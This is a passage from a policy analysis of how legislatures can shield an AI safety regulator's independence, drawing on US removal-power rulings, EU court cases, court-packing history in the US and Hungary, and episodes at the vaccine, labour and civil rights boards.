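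The majority based its constitutional argument for the exception on history. The First Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered only to private stockholders, and a second bank followed with similar independence. The majority treated the Federal Reserve as a successor to these banks and inferred that the founders wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy. The Congressional Research Service reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected in dissent that a few paragraphs could not resolve the "serious tension" with *Slaughter*.

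An AI regulator would struggle to claim the same exception. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the justices may look for precedents from the founding era, and it is hard to think of an institution of the 1790s that resembles a regulator of dangerous technology. The regulator's lawyers could argue from principle instead. The founders shielded the currency because even a suspicion of political manipulation could cause a calamity, and a safety finding is of little use if people suspect that it was written to please the president. But that argument applies to nuclear safety at least as well, and Sotomayor lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the bodies that *Slaughter* is likely to turn into purely executive agencies. If the argument fails to protect that commission, it is unlikely to protect a new AI regulator.

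Copying the Federal Reserve's structure would not help much either. In a 2025 order, the Supreme Court called the Fed "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025). Kagan objected that the Fed's independence rests on the same foundations as that of the agencies the Court was declining to protect. A new AI corporation with private shareholders would have a similar structure but not the Fed's historical link to the early banks, and frontier developers might be among its shareholders. Congress could instead place AI oversight inside the Fed. Sotomayor asks what happens to the Fed's exception if Congress gives it functions that the early banks never had. Nobody knows, so the move might endanger the Fed's independence without protecting AI oversight.

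The government also conceded in *Cook* that the Federal Reserve's protection was constitutional, but it would surely not concede this for an AI body. Only two members of the *Slaughter* majority joined the exception, although three of the four dissenters in *Cook* mainly objected to deciding so much at an early stage. A legislature would be unwise to build an AI regulator on the hope that the justices would extend the exception to it.

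### What Congress can still write into a statute

Congress can still decide which offices exist and how they reach decisions. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, quorums, supermajority votes and general procedural rules among the tools Congress has left.

| Provision in a federal statute | Position after *Slaughter* | What a president can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of seats | Valid | Leave seats empty |
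| Required expertise, or bans on industry ties | Valid if they leave a real choice of candidates | Pick the most compliant person who qualifies |
| Senate confirmation | Valid | Dismiss members and nominate nobody |
| Quorum or minimum number of votes | Valid | Stop the body by dismissing members |
| Fixed, staggered terms | Valid as an upper limit | End a term early |
| Limit on seats per party | No Supreme Court ruling | Dismiss the other party's members |
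| Removal only for cause | Invalid for members with executive power | Dismiss them at will |

A supermajority rule can force the president's party to win over at least one minority member, but only if it is worded carefully. If a five-member board needs the votes of four-fifths of the members in office, and the president dismisses both minority members, the remaining three can still act unanimously. A statute requiring four votes would prevent this. Courts enforce such minimums, as the Supreme Court did in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010) against a labour board with two members left. Such rules let the Senate or a minority stop a president's board from acting, but they cannot make the board act against a developer the president wants to leave alone.

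The law on party limits is less settled. *Myers* accepted that Congress may set qualifications for an office, as long as they do not narrow the field so far that Congress in effect makes the choice. Defenders treat a party limit as one more qualification, which still leaves the president millions of candidates. Critics reply that a president may want to consider party loyalty when choosing a deputy. When the National Rifle Association challenged the limit at the Federal Election Commission, a federal appeals court declined in 1993 to rule on it, because the Senate could insist on party balance without a statute. The critics gain support from Roberts's remark in *Slaughter* that Congress may not "saddle" a president with people he cannot work with.

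Gorsuch mentions in a footnote that the SEC and the Federal Election Commission never had removal protection in their statutes, though in practice this had generally not hurt their independence. Convention had protected them instead. A similar convention might protect an AI commission under some future president, but a new commission would not have one to rely on.

*Slaughter* also leaves room for bodies without executive power. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions, and he cited an older distinction between suing to enforce the law and powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A body that tested frontier models and reported to Congress might therefore keep for-cause protection. It could not license a model, fine a developer or take one to court, so acting on its findings would be left to an agency under the president. A published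 warning would at least make that agency's inaction visible. It is doubtful that such a body could compel a developer to hand over a model, because compulsion resembles enforcement.

Judges usually strike out the removal clause and keep the rest of the statute, which gives the president powers that Congress meant for an independent commission. According to Paul, Weiss, the justices did not decide whether the FTC's other powers can be separated from its removal clause. An AI statute could provide that certain powers, such as ordering a model off the market, lapse if members lose their protection from removal. But developers would then have a strong reason to challenge the removal clause, since winning would strip the regulator of those powers. A safer version would keep the powers but require a judge to approve each order once the protection is lost.

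*Slaughter* does not bind the states, because it interprets the president's powers, and a governor's powers depend on the state constitution. A state can still protect the members of its own AI board from removal, unless its courts read the state constitution the same way. However, Congress can override state regulation of AI with a federal law.

### Private regulators

Lawmakers might try to avoid presidential control by giving oversight to a private organisation, whose staff the president neither appoints nor dismisses. Several proposals for IVOs tend toward this approach. American courts have long accepted private regulators, provided a public agency has the final say. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it approved a scheme in which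 producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could accept, reject or change them.

The litigation over FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers under the SEC, concerns when the SEC must step in. FINRA sanctioned Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, and in 2023 began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. Most brokers cannot do business without FINRA membership, so expulsion may destroy a firm before the SEC reviews the case. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court let the rest of the proceeding continue, though one of the three judges would have halted all of it. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

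That ruling was preliminary, and it left undecided Alpine's more ambitious claim that FINRA's hearing officers exercise executive power and should therefore be subject to the constitutional rules on appointing and removing officials. In *Slaughter*, Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties. He was describing a public agency, but FINRA's opponents can now cite this against it. Appeals courts have also split over a private horse racing regulator that works under the FTC. One rejected its enforcement powers in 2024, while two others upheld the arrangement.

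An IVO that assesses a developer and reports to a public agency should be fairly safe under these precedents. If its refusal could by itself keep a model off the market, the statute should let the agency review the refusal before it takes effect. Being private only partly protects an IVO from the president, because he can dismiss the commissioners who supervise it. Tighter government control also carries a legal risk. If the government creates a corporation for public purposes and permanently appoints most of its directors, courts may treat the corporation as part of the government, as the Supreme Court did with the passenger railway Amtrak in 1995. *Slaughter* might then apply to it too.

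### What European judges protect

European governments have argued, much as Roberts did, that elected leaders must be able to answer for those who enforce the law. In the cases below, judges considered this argument while applying EU legislation that expressly requires independent regulators.

Authorities in Germany's states supervised how private companies handled personal data, but the state governments could review and overturn the authorities' decisions. An EU directive of 1995 required such authorities to act "with complete independence". Germany argued that this meant independence from the companies they supervised, and that democracy required ministerial control. In *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07, 2010), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected both arguments. It held that complete independence also excludes government influence, and that the mere risk of interference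 breaches the rule because officials may adjust their decisions in anticipation of it. On democracy, the judges noted that a parliament or government could still appoint the authorities' leaders, and that parliament could define their powers and require reports. The court declared Germany in breach, which obliged it to change the law.

Germany's reading would have guarded against influence from companies but not from governments. The judges saw that governments can also act in companies' interests, noting that a state government might want lenient enforcement for firms that matter to the local economy. A government with a national AI champion could want the same.

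Hungary's parliament elected András Jóri as data-protection commissioner in 2008 for six years. A new constitution took effect in January 2012, a new authority replaced his office, and his term ended almost three years early. Hungary said that it had merely changed its institutional model. In *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12), the EU Court of Justice accepted that a state may do so, but held that it must let the incumbent serve the full term unless grounds for removal already set out in law apply. Otherwise every supervisor would face the threat of a reorganisation, which would encourage obedience. The remedy was again a declaration, issued in April 2014, five months before Jóri's term would have expired, and his successor stayed in the job.

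In 2013 Spain merged its competition authority, its telecommunications regulator and several others into a single commission. It dismissed the telecommunications regulator's president, Bernardo Lorenzo, and a board member, Xabier Ormaetxea, before their terms ended. EU telecoms law allowed dismissal only if members no longer met conditions that national law had set in advance. In *Ormaetxea Garai* (C-424/15, 2016) the Court of Justice ruled that Spain could merge its regulators, as long as the new body was competent and independent. But the merger alone did not justify the dismissals without rules to ensure that such dismissals did not endanger the regulator's independence. Spain's Supreme Court had asked the Court only to interpret EU law, so the Spanish judges had to decide the remedy. Both men later joined the merged commission's board.

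These rulings protect a member's term better than they protect the organisation. A government can still restructure a regulator if it waits for the members' terms to end or gives them posts in the new body. Enforcement is also slow, since the European Commission normally has to return to court before a state that ignores a ruling can be fined. The protection also depends on what EU legislation requires in each field. The EU's AI Act obliges national authorities to act independently and impartially, but it sets no minimum term and lists no grounds for dismissal. Members of a national AI authority could invoke the three rulings, but they would have less legislation to support their case than members of a telecoms regulator have.

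### Binding the next legislature

A protection that the courts uphold lasts only as long as the law that contains it. A legislature normally has the same powers as the one before it, and when two statutes conflict, the later one prevails. The English jurist William Blackstone stated this rule in the eighteenth century, and the US Supreme Court still applies it. The next legislature can also get around a clause that forbids repeal, or requires a two-thirds vote for it, by repealing that clause first.

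In Britain, for example, the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons to vote for an early election, unless the House had lost confidence in the government. In 2019 Boris Johnson's government failed three times to reach that number. It then introduced a short bill, which needed only a simple majority, to set an election date regardless of the Act.

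Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule challenged the rule against entrenchment in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002). They argued that nothing in the US Constitution forbids Congress to entrench a statute, and that legislatures already bind their successors by, for example, borrowing money, signing contracts or confirming judges for life. They saw entrenchment as another way to make credible promises and thought courts should permit it. John Roberts (a law professor, not the chief justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that entrenchment would let a temporary majority keep ruling after voters had rejected it. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport took a middle position the same year, arguing that a legislature might require a supermajority to repeal a law if it had passed the law by a comparable supermajority. That condition would at least stop a bare majority from entrenching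 its own AI commission just before it loses power. The courts have not adopted either proposal, so Congress cannot rely on entrenchment being upheld.

Constitutional protection is more reliable, but only against a government that lacks the votes to amend the constitution. Hungary's governing alliance held two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2011 and replaced the constitution. EU law still bound Hungary, because no member state can change that law alone. The EU treaties, which change only if every member state agrees, also require data-protection authorities to be independent. The treaties have no such clause for AI regulators, whose independence rests on the AI Act. The EU legislature can amend that act by its usual majorities.

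Some American states let voters pass laws directly. California's constitution forbids the legislature to amend or repeal such a law without another popular vote, unless the law itself permits it. In 2018 the legislature passed a privacy statute to persuade Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, to withdraw a ballot measure. He feared that lawmakers would later weaken the statute, so he proposed another measure, Proposition 24, which about 56 per cent of voters approved in 2020. It created the California Privacy Protection Agency. The legislature may amend the measure by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose. California's Supreme Court enforced a similar condition in 1995, when it struck down an amendment to an insurance measure because the amendment did not further the measure's purpose.

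The agency's five board members have no for-cause protection. The governor appoints two, including the chair, and the attorney general, a Senate committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Each appointing authority can dismiss its own appointees at will, so a governor needs another office's help to gain a majority. That help may be easy to find when one party holds all these offices. The measure also guaranteed the agency $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and barred members, for a year after leaving, from working for companies that had recently faced enforcement under the law. Congress could not copy this appointment system for a federal regulator, because it may not appoint officials who enforce the law.

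Voters can also entrench rules that companies want. In the same election, Uber, Lyft and other platforms spent around $200 million on Proposition 22, which let them keep treating their drivers as contractors. Its terms require a seven-eighths vote in each chamber to amend it, and any amendment must be consistent with its purpose. A frontier developer could afford a similar campaign for a weak AI regulator, and the legislature would then find it as hard to strengthen that regulator as to weaken the privacy agency.

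## Cases in which the members or the number of seats were changed

Congress sets the size of the US Supreme Court by ordinary law, just as it would set the size of an AI commission. The Constitution requires one supreme court but does not set the number of justices. Congress set the number at six in 1789 and changed it seven times between 1801 and 1869, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts.

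| Year | Seats | Administrative reason | Partisan advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1801 | 6 to 5 | Justices no longer had to travel to lower courts | Outgoing Federalists hoped to deny Thomas Jefferson an appointment |
| 1802 | 5 to 6 | The travel duty returned | Jefferson's party restored his chance to appoint |
| 1807 | 6 to 7 | A new circuit for new states | Jefferson chose the seventh justice |
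| 1837 | 7 to 9 | Two more circuits | Democrats trusted Andrew Jackson to choose, and most circuits now covered slave-holding territory |
| 1863 | 9 to 10 | A new circuit on the west coast | Abraham Lincoln could add an anti-slavery justice |
| 1866 | 10 to 7 | A smaller bench with an odd number | Republicans in Congress distrusted President Andrew Johnson |
| 1869 | 7 to 9 | One justice for each circuit | Republicans trusted President Ulysses Grant |

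Most of these reasons come from the *Final Report* (2021) of the Presidential Commission on the Supreme Court of the United States, a panel of scholars, lawyers and former judges whom President Biden appointed. In this period each justice usually also sat as a judge in a regional circuit, so adding a circuit was a sensible reason to add a justice. But the commission found that every change also tended to serve one party. A law that allowed new seats only for administrative reasons would probably have stopped none of these bills, because their supporters always had such a reason.

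Congress made the Court smaller by abolishing seats as they fell vacant, never by dismissing a justice, so reductions were slow. No seat fell vacant before the 1801 act was repealed, so the Federalists gained nothing from the planned reduction. Under the 1866 act, the Court had shrunk only to eight members by the time Congress raised the number again. Even so, the 1866 act prevented Johnson from filling the seats it abolished.

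### Why Roosevelt's plan failed

In 1935 and 1936 the Court struck down major parts of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme against the Depression. In 1937, after a landslide re-election, he proposed appointing one extra justice for every justice over seventy who did not retire within six months, up to a Court of fifteen. He first said this would help with the caseload, but in a radio address on 9 March he made it plain that he wanted different decisions. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes still answered the caseload argument, writing to a senator that more judges would mean more people to hear, consult and convince.

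Existing law did not stop Roosevelt from proposing new seats on the Supreme Court. The Justice Department had compared options for nearly two years, and its officials recommended adding seats as the only quick method that was certainly constitutional.

Observers usually counted three of the nine justices as reliably friendly to the New Deal, so Roosevelt would have needed four new seats for a majority (seven votes of thirteen). Six new seats would have given him nine votes of fifteen. A compromise that Congress was still considering in the summer would have given him the four seats he needed.

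Democrats held more than 70 per cent of the seats in both chambers, so Roosevelt's bill could pass even if many of them voted against it. In June the Senate Judiciary Committee nevertheless voted ten to eight against the bill, calling it "a needless, futile, and utterly dangerous abandonment of constitutional principle". A version that added fewer seats still had considerable support. But the Court had begun to uphold economic regulation that spring, which removed much of the reason for the bill. Then Joe Robinson, the Senate majority leader and the bill's chief advocate, died suddenly, and the plan failed in July.

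Roosevelt's plan to add justices failed mainly because his own party was divided, though the judges and chance also played a part. Public custom was a smaller factor. The Court had had nine seats for 68 years, and newspapers condemned the plan, but Roosevelt's officials could cite earlier changes in the Court's size as precedents. The Presidential Commission dates the strong convention against court-packing to the decades after his defeat. An AI commission with a new rule fixing its size would have no such history to protect it.

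Roosevelt may also have got what he wanted. He later counted the episode among the most important domestic achievements of his first two terms, because the Court stopped blocking his laws. Scholars still disagree about why the justices changed course. If they were responding to his threat to add seats, the threat changed the Court's decisions without changing its size.

In the 1950s Senator John Butler proposed a constitutional amendment to fix the number of Supreme Court justices at nine. It won two-thirds of the Senate vote but failed in the House, where some members thought a later Congress might have good reasons to change the number. One of them, Emanuel Celler, had fought Roosevelt's plan to add justices. An ordinary statute therefore still sets the number of seats.

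A party can also change the Court by deciding when to fill those seats. Justice Antonin Scalia died 269 days before the 2016 election, and the Senate's Republican majority gave President Obama's nominee neither a hearing nor a vote. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died 46 days before the 2020 election, and Republicans confirmed her successor before election day. The number of seats set by statute stayed at nine throughout.

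### Hungary's two-thirds rule

Hungary's parliament elected the eleven members of the Constitutional Court, which can annul laws, to nine-year terms by a two-thirds vote. According to *New Challenges to Constitutional Adjudication in Europe*, the two-thirds requirement was meant to keep partisans off the court by making government and opposition agree on candidates.

In 2010 Fidesz, led by Viktor Orbán, and its small ally won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to elect judges and amend the constitution without the opposition.

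*Court-Packing Accomplished* (Szente, 2023) describes how Hungary's Fidesz government changed the membership of the Constitutional Court. The government first changed the nominating committee, which had given each party in parliament an equal voice, so that it reflected the parties' shares of seats. Parliament then raised the number of judges from eleven to fifteen. A majority of fifteen is eight, so Fidesz needed ordinary vacancies as well as the four new seats, but the new seats gave it a majority sooner. By 2016 the governing parties had nominated every member.

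Parliament also cut the court's powers. It removed most review of tax and budget laws and ended citizens' right to challenge laws that did not personally affect them. In 2013 it repealed all the court's rulings from before the new constitution took effect.

The older judges resisted for a while, annulling a retroactive tax on officials' severance pay and a law that let authorities punish homeless people for living in public spaces. But the governing parties wrote most of the provisions the court had struck down into the constitution. Even a court with a majority opposed to the government could not have resisted for long when parliament was able to do that.

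The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union reports that it and two other Hungarian organisations compared the court's rulings in 23 high-profile cases from before and after Fidesz's judges formed a majority. All ten earlier rulings went against the government's interests, while ten of the thirteen later rulings favoured the government. If the ten favourable rulings had fallen at random among the 23 cases, the chance of finding none in the first ten would be about 1 in 4,000.

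Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the selection of cases may be biased, because critics of the government chose them. The constitution had also changed in the meantime, and Szente warns that some differences in the court's rulings may reflect the new text. He still concludes that the court came to serve the government. It did so partly by using delay to avoid deciding several awkward cases, including one about a law aimed at the Central European University, and a count of rulings would not include these delays.

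### The same tools in other hands

In April 2026 a new party, Tisza, won two-thirds of the seats in the Hungarian parliament and ended sixteen years of Fidesz government. The Constitutional Court was made up of Fidesz nominees with twelve-year terms. In July Tisza amended the constitution to restore an age limit of 70 for judges, which ended the terms of four of them, including the court's president, on 1 September. The amendment also limited service in parliament to twelve years and barred anyone who had reached that limit from the court. This removed a fifth judge, the former defence minister Csaba Hende, according to taz's *Verfassungsreform in Ungarn*.

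Parliament elected Pál Sonnevend to replace Hende in July, and it elected five more judges on 15 September, one of them for a seat that falls vacant in November. All six were Tisza's candidates. Sonnevend has since become the court's president, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Öt új alkotmánybírót választott a tiszás többség* (2026).

From November, judges chosen by Tisza will hold six of the fifteen seats, two short of a majority. But the full court needs ten judges to decide a case, so those six could block a decision by staying away. In June, Daily News Hungary reported that seven judges had withdrawn from a case brought by Tamás Sulyok, then the country's president. The court had to take the case off its agenda.

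It is hard to say whether Tisza is repairing the court or capturing it in turn. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), lawyers from the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, accept that a country may sometimes have to remove officials who helped to erode the rule of law. They object to the age limit because it removes some of the judges whom one party chose and spares younger ones. They would have ended the term of every judge elected without meaningful opposition involvement, and given today's opposition a real say over the successors.

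In Tisza's favour, the amendment also limits Tisza's own government by restoring the court's power to review tax and budget laws and letting the judges elect their own president. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*, reports these arguments but warns that any later government with a constitutional majority could use the same precedent to cut terms short. Fidesz has already declared the new judges illegitimate and said it would revisit their election after a change of power, according to Portfolio's *Hamvába halt a Fidesz-KDNP bojkottja, megválasztották az új alkotmánybírákat* (2026). De Figueiredo's model predicts this pattern, in which each side overturns whatever it can once tolerance has broken down. Whether the new judges annul any of Tisza's laws will be the better test of its intentions.

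### The Commission on Civil Rights and its party limit

Congress created the US Commission on Civil Rights in 1957 to investigate and report on discrimination. The commission has no enforcement power. The original statute provided for six members, no more than three from one party. It set no terms of office and had no provision for removing members.

President Reagan opposed racial quotas, and by 1983 the commission had become a persistent critic of his civil rights policy. That May he nominated three new members. When the Senate delayed, he dismissed Mary Frances Berry, Blandina Cardenas Ramirez and Murray Saltzman in October. His nominees were all Democrats who shared his opposition to quotas, so the party limit did not rule them out.

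The timing favoured Reagan because the commission's legal authority had just expired, and it had sixty days to wind up its affairs. To preserve it, its defenders in Congress needed either his signature or enough votes to override a veto. Berry and Ramirez sued, and in November a federal judge ordered that they stay in office temporarily. Congress and the White House agreed on a new statute about two weeks later.

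In the 1983 act, Congress responded to a dismissal with almost every protection available to it. The act changed the number of seats to eight. The president fills four, and congressional leaders fill the other four, which they divide between the parties. Members serve six-year terms, the president may remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, and no party may hold more than four seats.

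Democratic leaders in Congress used their appointments to return Berry and Ramirez, but they could not restore the old majority. Reagan filled four seats and Republican leaders in Congress filled two. In January 1984 the new commission voted six to two to condemn a promotion quota in Detroit's police department. When the parties share the congressional seats, a president who appoints half of the board needs only one ally among the congressional appointees to form a majority.

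Twenty years later, changes of party registration got round the party limit. The Boston Globe reported in 2007 that two members whom Republicans had appointed as Republicans had re-registered as independents. That left only two registered Republicans, so President George W. Bush could appoint two more in December 2004. Conservatives then held six of the eight seats, four as Republicans and two as independents. The Justice Department had advised that this was lawful because the limit applied to members' affiliations at the time of the new appointments. Conservatives could also point out that Berry, a liberal who chaired the commission until that month, had sat as an independent.

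How well a party limit works depends on how the law defines party membership. Lawmakers could count anyone who belonged to a party in the previous five years as still belonging to it, and forbid members to change registration during their terms. These rules would have blocked the 2004 manoeuvre but not Reagan's 1983 nominations, because those nominees really were Democrats.

Letting opposition leaders choose the minority members would work better, because they have a reason to pick people who will oppose the government. Congress could probably use this method for an AI body that only tested models and published the results, though not for one that enforced the law.

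### The vaccine committee and its charter

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends which vaccines Americans should receive and when. It only gives advice, but under other laws a federal programme buys recommended vaccines for children from poorer families, and most private insurers must cover the vaccines on ACIP's list.

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members. According to History of Vaccines, he said that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it had acted as a "rubber stamp" for new vaccines. He was in effect accusing it of capture by the industry, and he used that accusation to justify replacing every member.

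It matters which of the committee's rules came from Congress:

| Matter | Source of the rule | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of members, length of terms, required expertise | The committee's charter | The health secretary |
| Fair balance of viewpoints | Federal Advisory Committee Act | Congress |
| No inappropriate influence by the official who appoints the members | Federal Advisory Committee Act | Congress |
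| Consequences of a recommendation for insurance and free vaccines | Other federal statutes | Congress |
| Protection from dismissal | None | |

The secretary must renew the charter every two years and can rewrite it when he does. The charter contained the closest thing to rules on size and composition, so the official those rules were supposed to restrain could change them. Until he rewrites the charter, though, opponents can try to hold him to it.

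The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in Boston on 7 July 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *Judge allows providers' lawsuit against RFK Jr.'s ACIP changes to move forward* quotes their complaint, which alleged that Kennedy had ignored the charter's requirement that members have relevant experience and had chosen people for their views on vaccines. The complaint also alleged that the new committee violated the statute because it was unbalanced and under his influence.

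On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy issued a preliminary injunction suspending the appointments of 13 new members, every vote of the reconstituted committee, and a January 2026 revision of the childhood vaccine schedule (American Association of Immunologists, *Federal Court Blocks U.S. Vaccine Policy Overhaul*, 2026). BioSpace's *Kennedy's Vaccine Policy Overhaul Stymied by Federal Judge* quotes his finding that Kennedy had replaced the members "without undertaking any of the rigorous screening" that had been customary for decades. This weakens Kennedy's stated reason for replacing the old members, because a secretary worried about conflicts of interest would want more screening of the new ones.

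The department postponed the committee's next meeting. According to BioSpace's *HHS Denies Disbandment of CDC Vaccine Advisory Group*, Robert Malone, the committee's vice chair, wrote online that the government would disband the committee and start again because this would be quicker than an appeal, but the department denied this. The government filed a notice of appeal on 29 April 2026, according to the docket of *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v. Kennedy et al* (2026). The injunction rests on what the judge thought the plaintiffs were likely to prove, so it could still be reversed on appeal or after a full trial.

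Nine months passed between the dismissals and the injunction. In that time the new committee voted to remove a preservative, thimerosal, from flu vaccines, and the government cut the number of vaccines it recommends as routine for children. Although the court could suspend those decisions, they had already affected parents and doctors. Suspending the new members also did not by itself reinstate the dismissed ones.

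Even so, the case is somewhat encouraging for people who write composition rules, because a vague statutory requirement for fair balance gave outsiders grounds to sue even though the members had no protection from dismissal. It is also a warning for AI legislation. A law might let a developer release a model once a federal testing centre has cleared it, or let insurers rely on the centre's findings. If one official can rewrite the centre's charter, that official can in practice change what those laws require.

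### Boards without a quorum

A board can also stop working because nobody fills its seats. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees who say their agencies unlawfully dismissed or disciplined them. Its three members serve seven-year terms and have statutory protection from removal. No more than two may come from one party, and two make a quorum.

In January 2017 the board's chair left, and Mark Robbins was the only remaining member. He kept reading files and recording votes, but the board could not decide any case without a second vote. When his term ended in early 2019, his votes lapsed and the board had no members for the first time. President Trump had nominated replacements, but the Senate never held a final vote on them. The board regained a quorum only in March 2022, under President Biden.

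By then 3,793 cases were waiting, about 60 for every month without a quorum. The board's administrative judges had kept issuing initial decisions. Employees who lost could go straight to court, but those who won had to wait if their agency asked the board for a review. The new members took almost three years to clear nearly all of the backlog. It is not clear that anyone planned this paralysis, since the president did send nominees to the Senate. In 2025, however, Trump dismissed one of the members, and the board lost its quorum again for about half a year.

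In January 2025, Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving one Republican and no quorum. The board reviews how the government's counter-terrorism programmes, including mass surveillance, affect privacy. It has five seats, of which one party may hold no more than three, and a quorum of three. The remaining member could not adopt a report in the board's name. Two of the dismissed members sued. A district judge ruled for them in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended that ruling within weeks.

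The vacancies put an international agreement in doubt. In 2023 the European Commission allowed companies to send Europeans' personal data to the United States partly because this board would check how American intelligence agencies handled complaints. A European court upheld the decision in September 2025, but it judged the arrangements as they stood in 2023. If governments agree to rely on each other's tests of AI models, an empty board in one country could put that agreement in doubt too.

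The board's earlier history shows how little a stronger statute can achieve by itself. In 2007 Congress took the board out of the White House and made it an independent agency, which gave it more independence on paper than it had ever had. All its seats then stood empty until 2012.

### Decisions without a quorum

The National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and unions, tried to keep working despite vacancies. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, but it may delegate its powers to a group of three, any two of whom may act. In December 2007 the board had four members, and two were about to leave. The four delegated the board's powers to a group of three that included one of the departing members. For the next 27 months the two remaining members, a Democrat and a Republican, decided almost 600 cases on which they could agree.

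New Process Steel, a manufacturer that lost one of these cases, argued in court that the board's two remaining members had no authority to decide it. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010). The majority held that when the board delegates its powers to a group of three members, the group must keep three members for the delegation to remain valid. The dissenters thought that Congress had meant to let the board go on working when only two remained.

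Many of the parties had already settled or complied, but 96 of the two-member decisions were then before the courts, and the board had to reconsider cases it had already decided. In January 2012 President Obama filled three of the board's seats without the Senate's consent while the Senate was holding only brief, formal sessions. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled these appointments invalid in 2014, which cast doubt on several hundred more decisions.

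New Process Steel had not caused the vacancies, but it could use them to challenge an order against it. A frontier developer could likewise challenge a safety order from an AI board that was short of members. A statute can reduce this risk by specifying which powers pass to senior staff when the board lacks a quorum, and for how long. Issuing emergency orders and receiving incident reports are good candidates. Staff should probably not be able to grant new approvals, because otherwise a government could gain permanent control by leaving the board empty.

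### What the cases have in common

In these cases, those who had the votes changed the number of seats in the law. The others dismissed members or left seats empty, but nobody simply ignored the legal number. Rules fixing the number of seats held best when the president lacked the legislature's support, as Johnson did in 1866 and Roosevelt unexpectedly did in 1937. Limits on how many members could belong to one party were less effective. Reagan found agreeable Democrats, Bush benefited from a change of party registration, and the limit on the privacy board did not stop Trump from dismissing every Democrat.

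Courts intervened, but late. Murphy's injunction came nine months after the dismissals, and the ruling on the labour board came after the board had spent more than two years issuing decisions of doubtful validity. A government that wants only a few particular decisions can get them before the court rules and accept losing the case afterwards.

These are also nearly all cases in which a government restructured a body. Companies appear only as a litigant in the labour case and as the alleged captors of the vaccine committee, so the cases are weak evidence about influence by a dominant developer.

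The historical cases are also hard to interpret because historians write about boards that somebody attacked. Suppose that governments would like to pack 20 boards that have a fixed number of seats. The rule deters 15 of those governments, five go ahead, and four succeed. Anyone who studied only the five attempts would find a success rate of 80 per cent and might conclude that size rules are useless, although the rule protected 15 of the 20 boards. But the record would look the same if only five governments had ever wanted to pack a board and the rule had deterred none of them. To find out which is true, researchers would have to compare boards with and without the rule, including all those that nobody tried to pack, rather than collect more accounts of attempts.

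Some of the boards that survived unchanged may also be misleading examples. If members soften their decisions to avoid dismissal, their board keeps its seats, members and quorum, and looks successful from outside.

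## Cases in which the body was split, merged, abolished or defunded

A rule that fixes a board's seats and members does little to protect it if the government can move its duties elsewhere, merge it with another office or stop funding it. The four cases here involve two American regulators, an advisory office of the US Congress, and a group of Mexican regulators, most of which had constitutional autonomy. Reformers broke up both American regulators because they thought the regulators were too favorable to the industries they regulated, and a strict rule against restructuring could have prevented this.

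### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress established the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. In 1954 it gave the AEC the conflicting tasks of encouraging civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. According to the *History* published by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC tried to protect the public without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry".

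The conflict became obvious in 1956, when utilities wanted to build the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit and the AEC's own expert committee on reactor safety had doubts about it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recounts that the AEC withheld the experts' report from the governor of Michigan and from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, attended the ground-breaking while his agency was still reviewing the licence application. The AEC then issued a "conditional" construction permit. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the expert committee in statute.

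Whether this was capture is debatable, though the distinction may not have mattered much to people living near a reactor. Congress had told the AEC to promote nuclear power, so a commissioner who favoured the builders was following part of the statute. Carpenter and Moss's definition also requires evidence that the industry caused the leniency, and the AEC had its own reasons to want reactors built.

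By 1974 the regulators were still a small part of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) puts regulation at 14 per cent of the AEC's spending on civilian reactors that year, up from 4 per cent in 1969. The regulatory division, which the committee called "weak and undernourished", had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 employees. It relied on outside contractors for its safety research, most of which they did in laboratories that the AEC owned.

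Several groups wanted the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) broken up, for different reasons. After the oil shortages of 1973, President Nixon's administration mainly wanted one agency for all energy research. Its bill would have moved the AEC's research into that agency, renamed what remained the Nuclear Energy Commission and left the regulatory division as it was. The Union of Concerned Scientists, Friends of the Earth and an executive from the reactor builder Westinghouse testified at the hearings. The Senate committee rewrote the regulatory half of the bill to give the new commission its own research staff and direct supervision of its safety officials.

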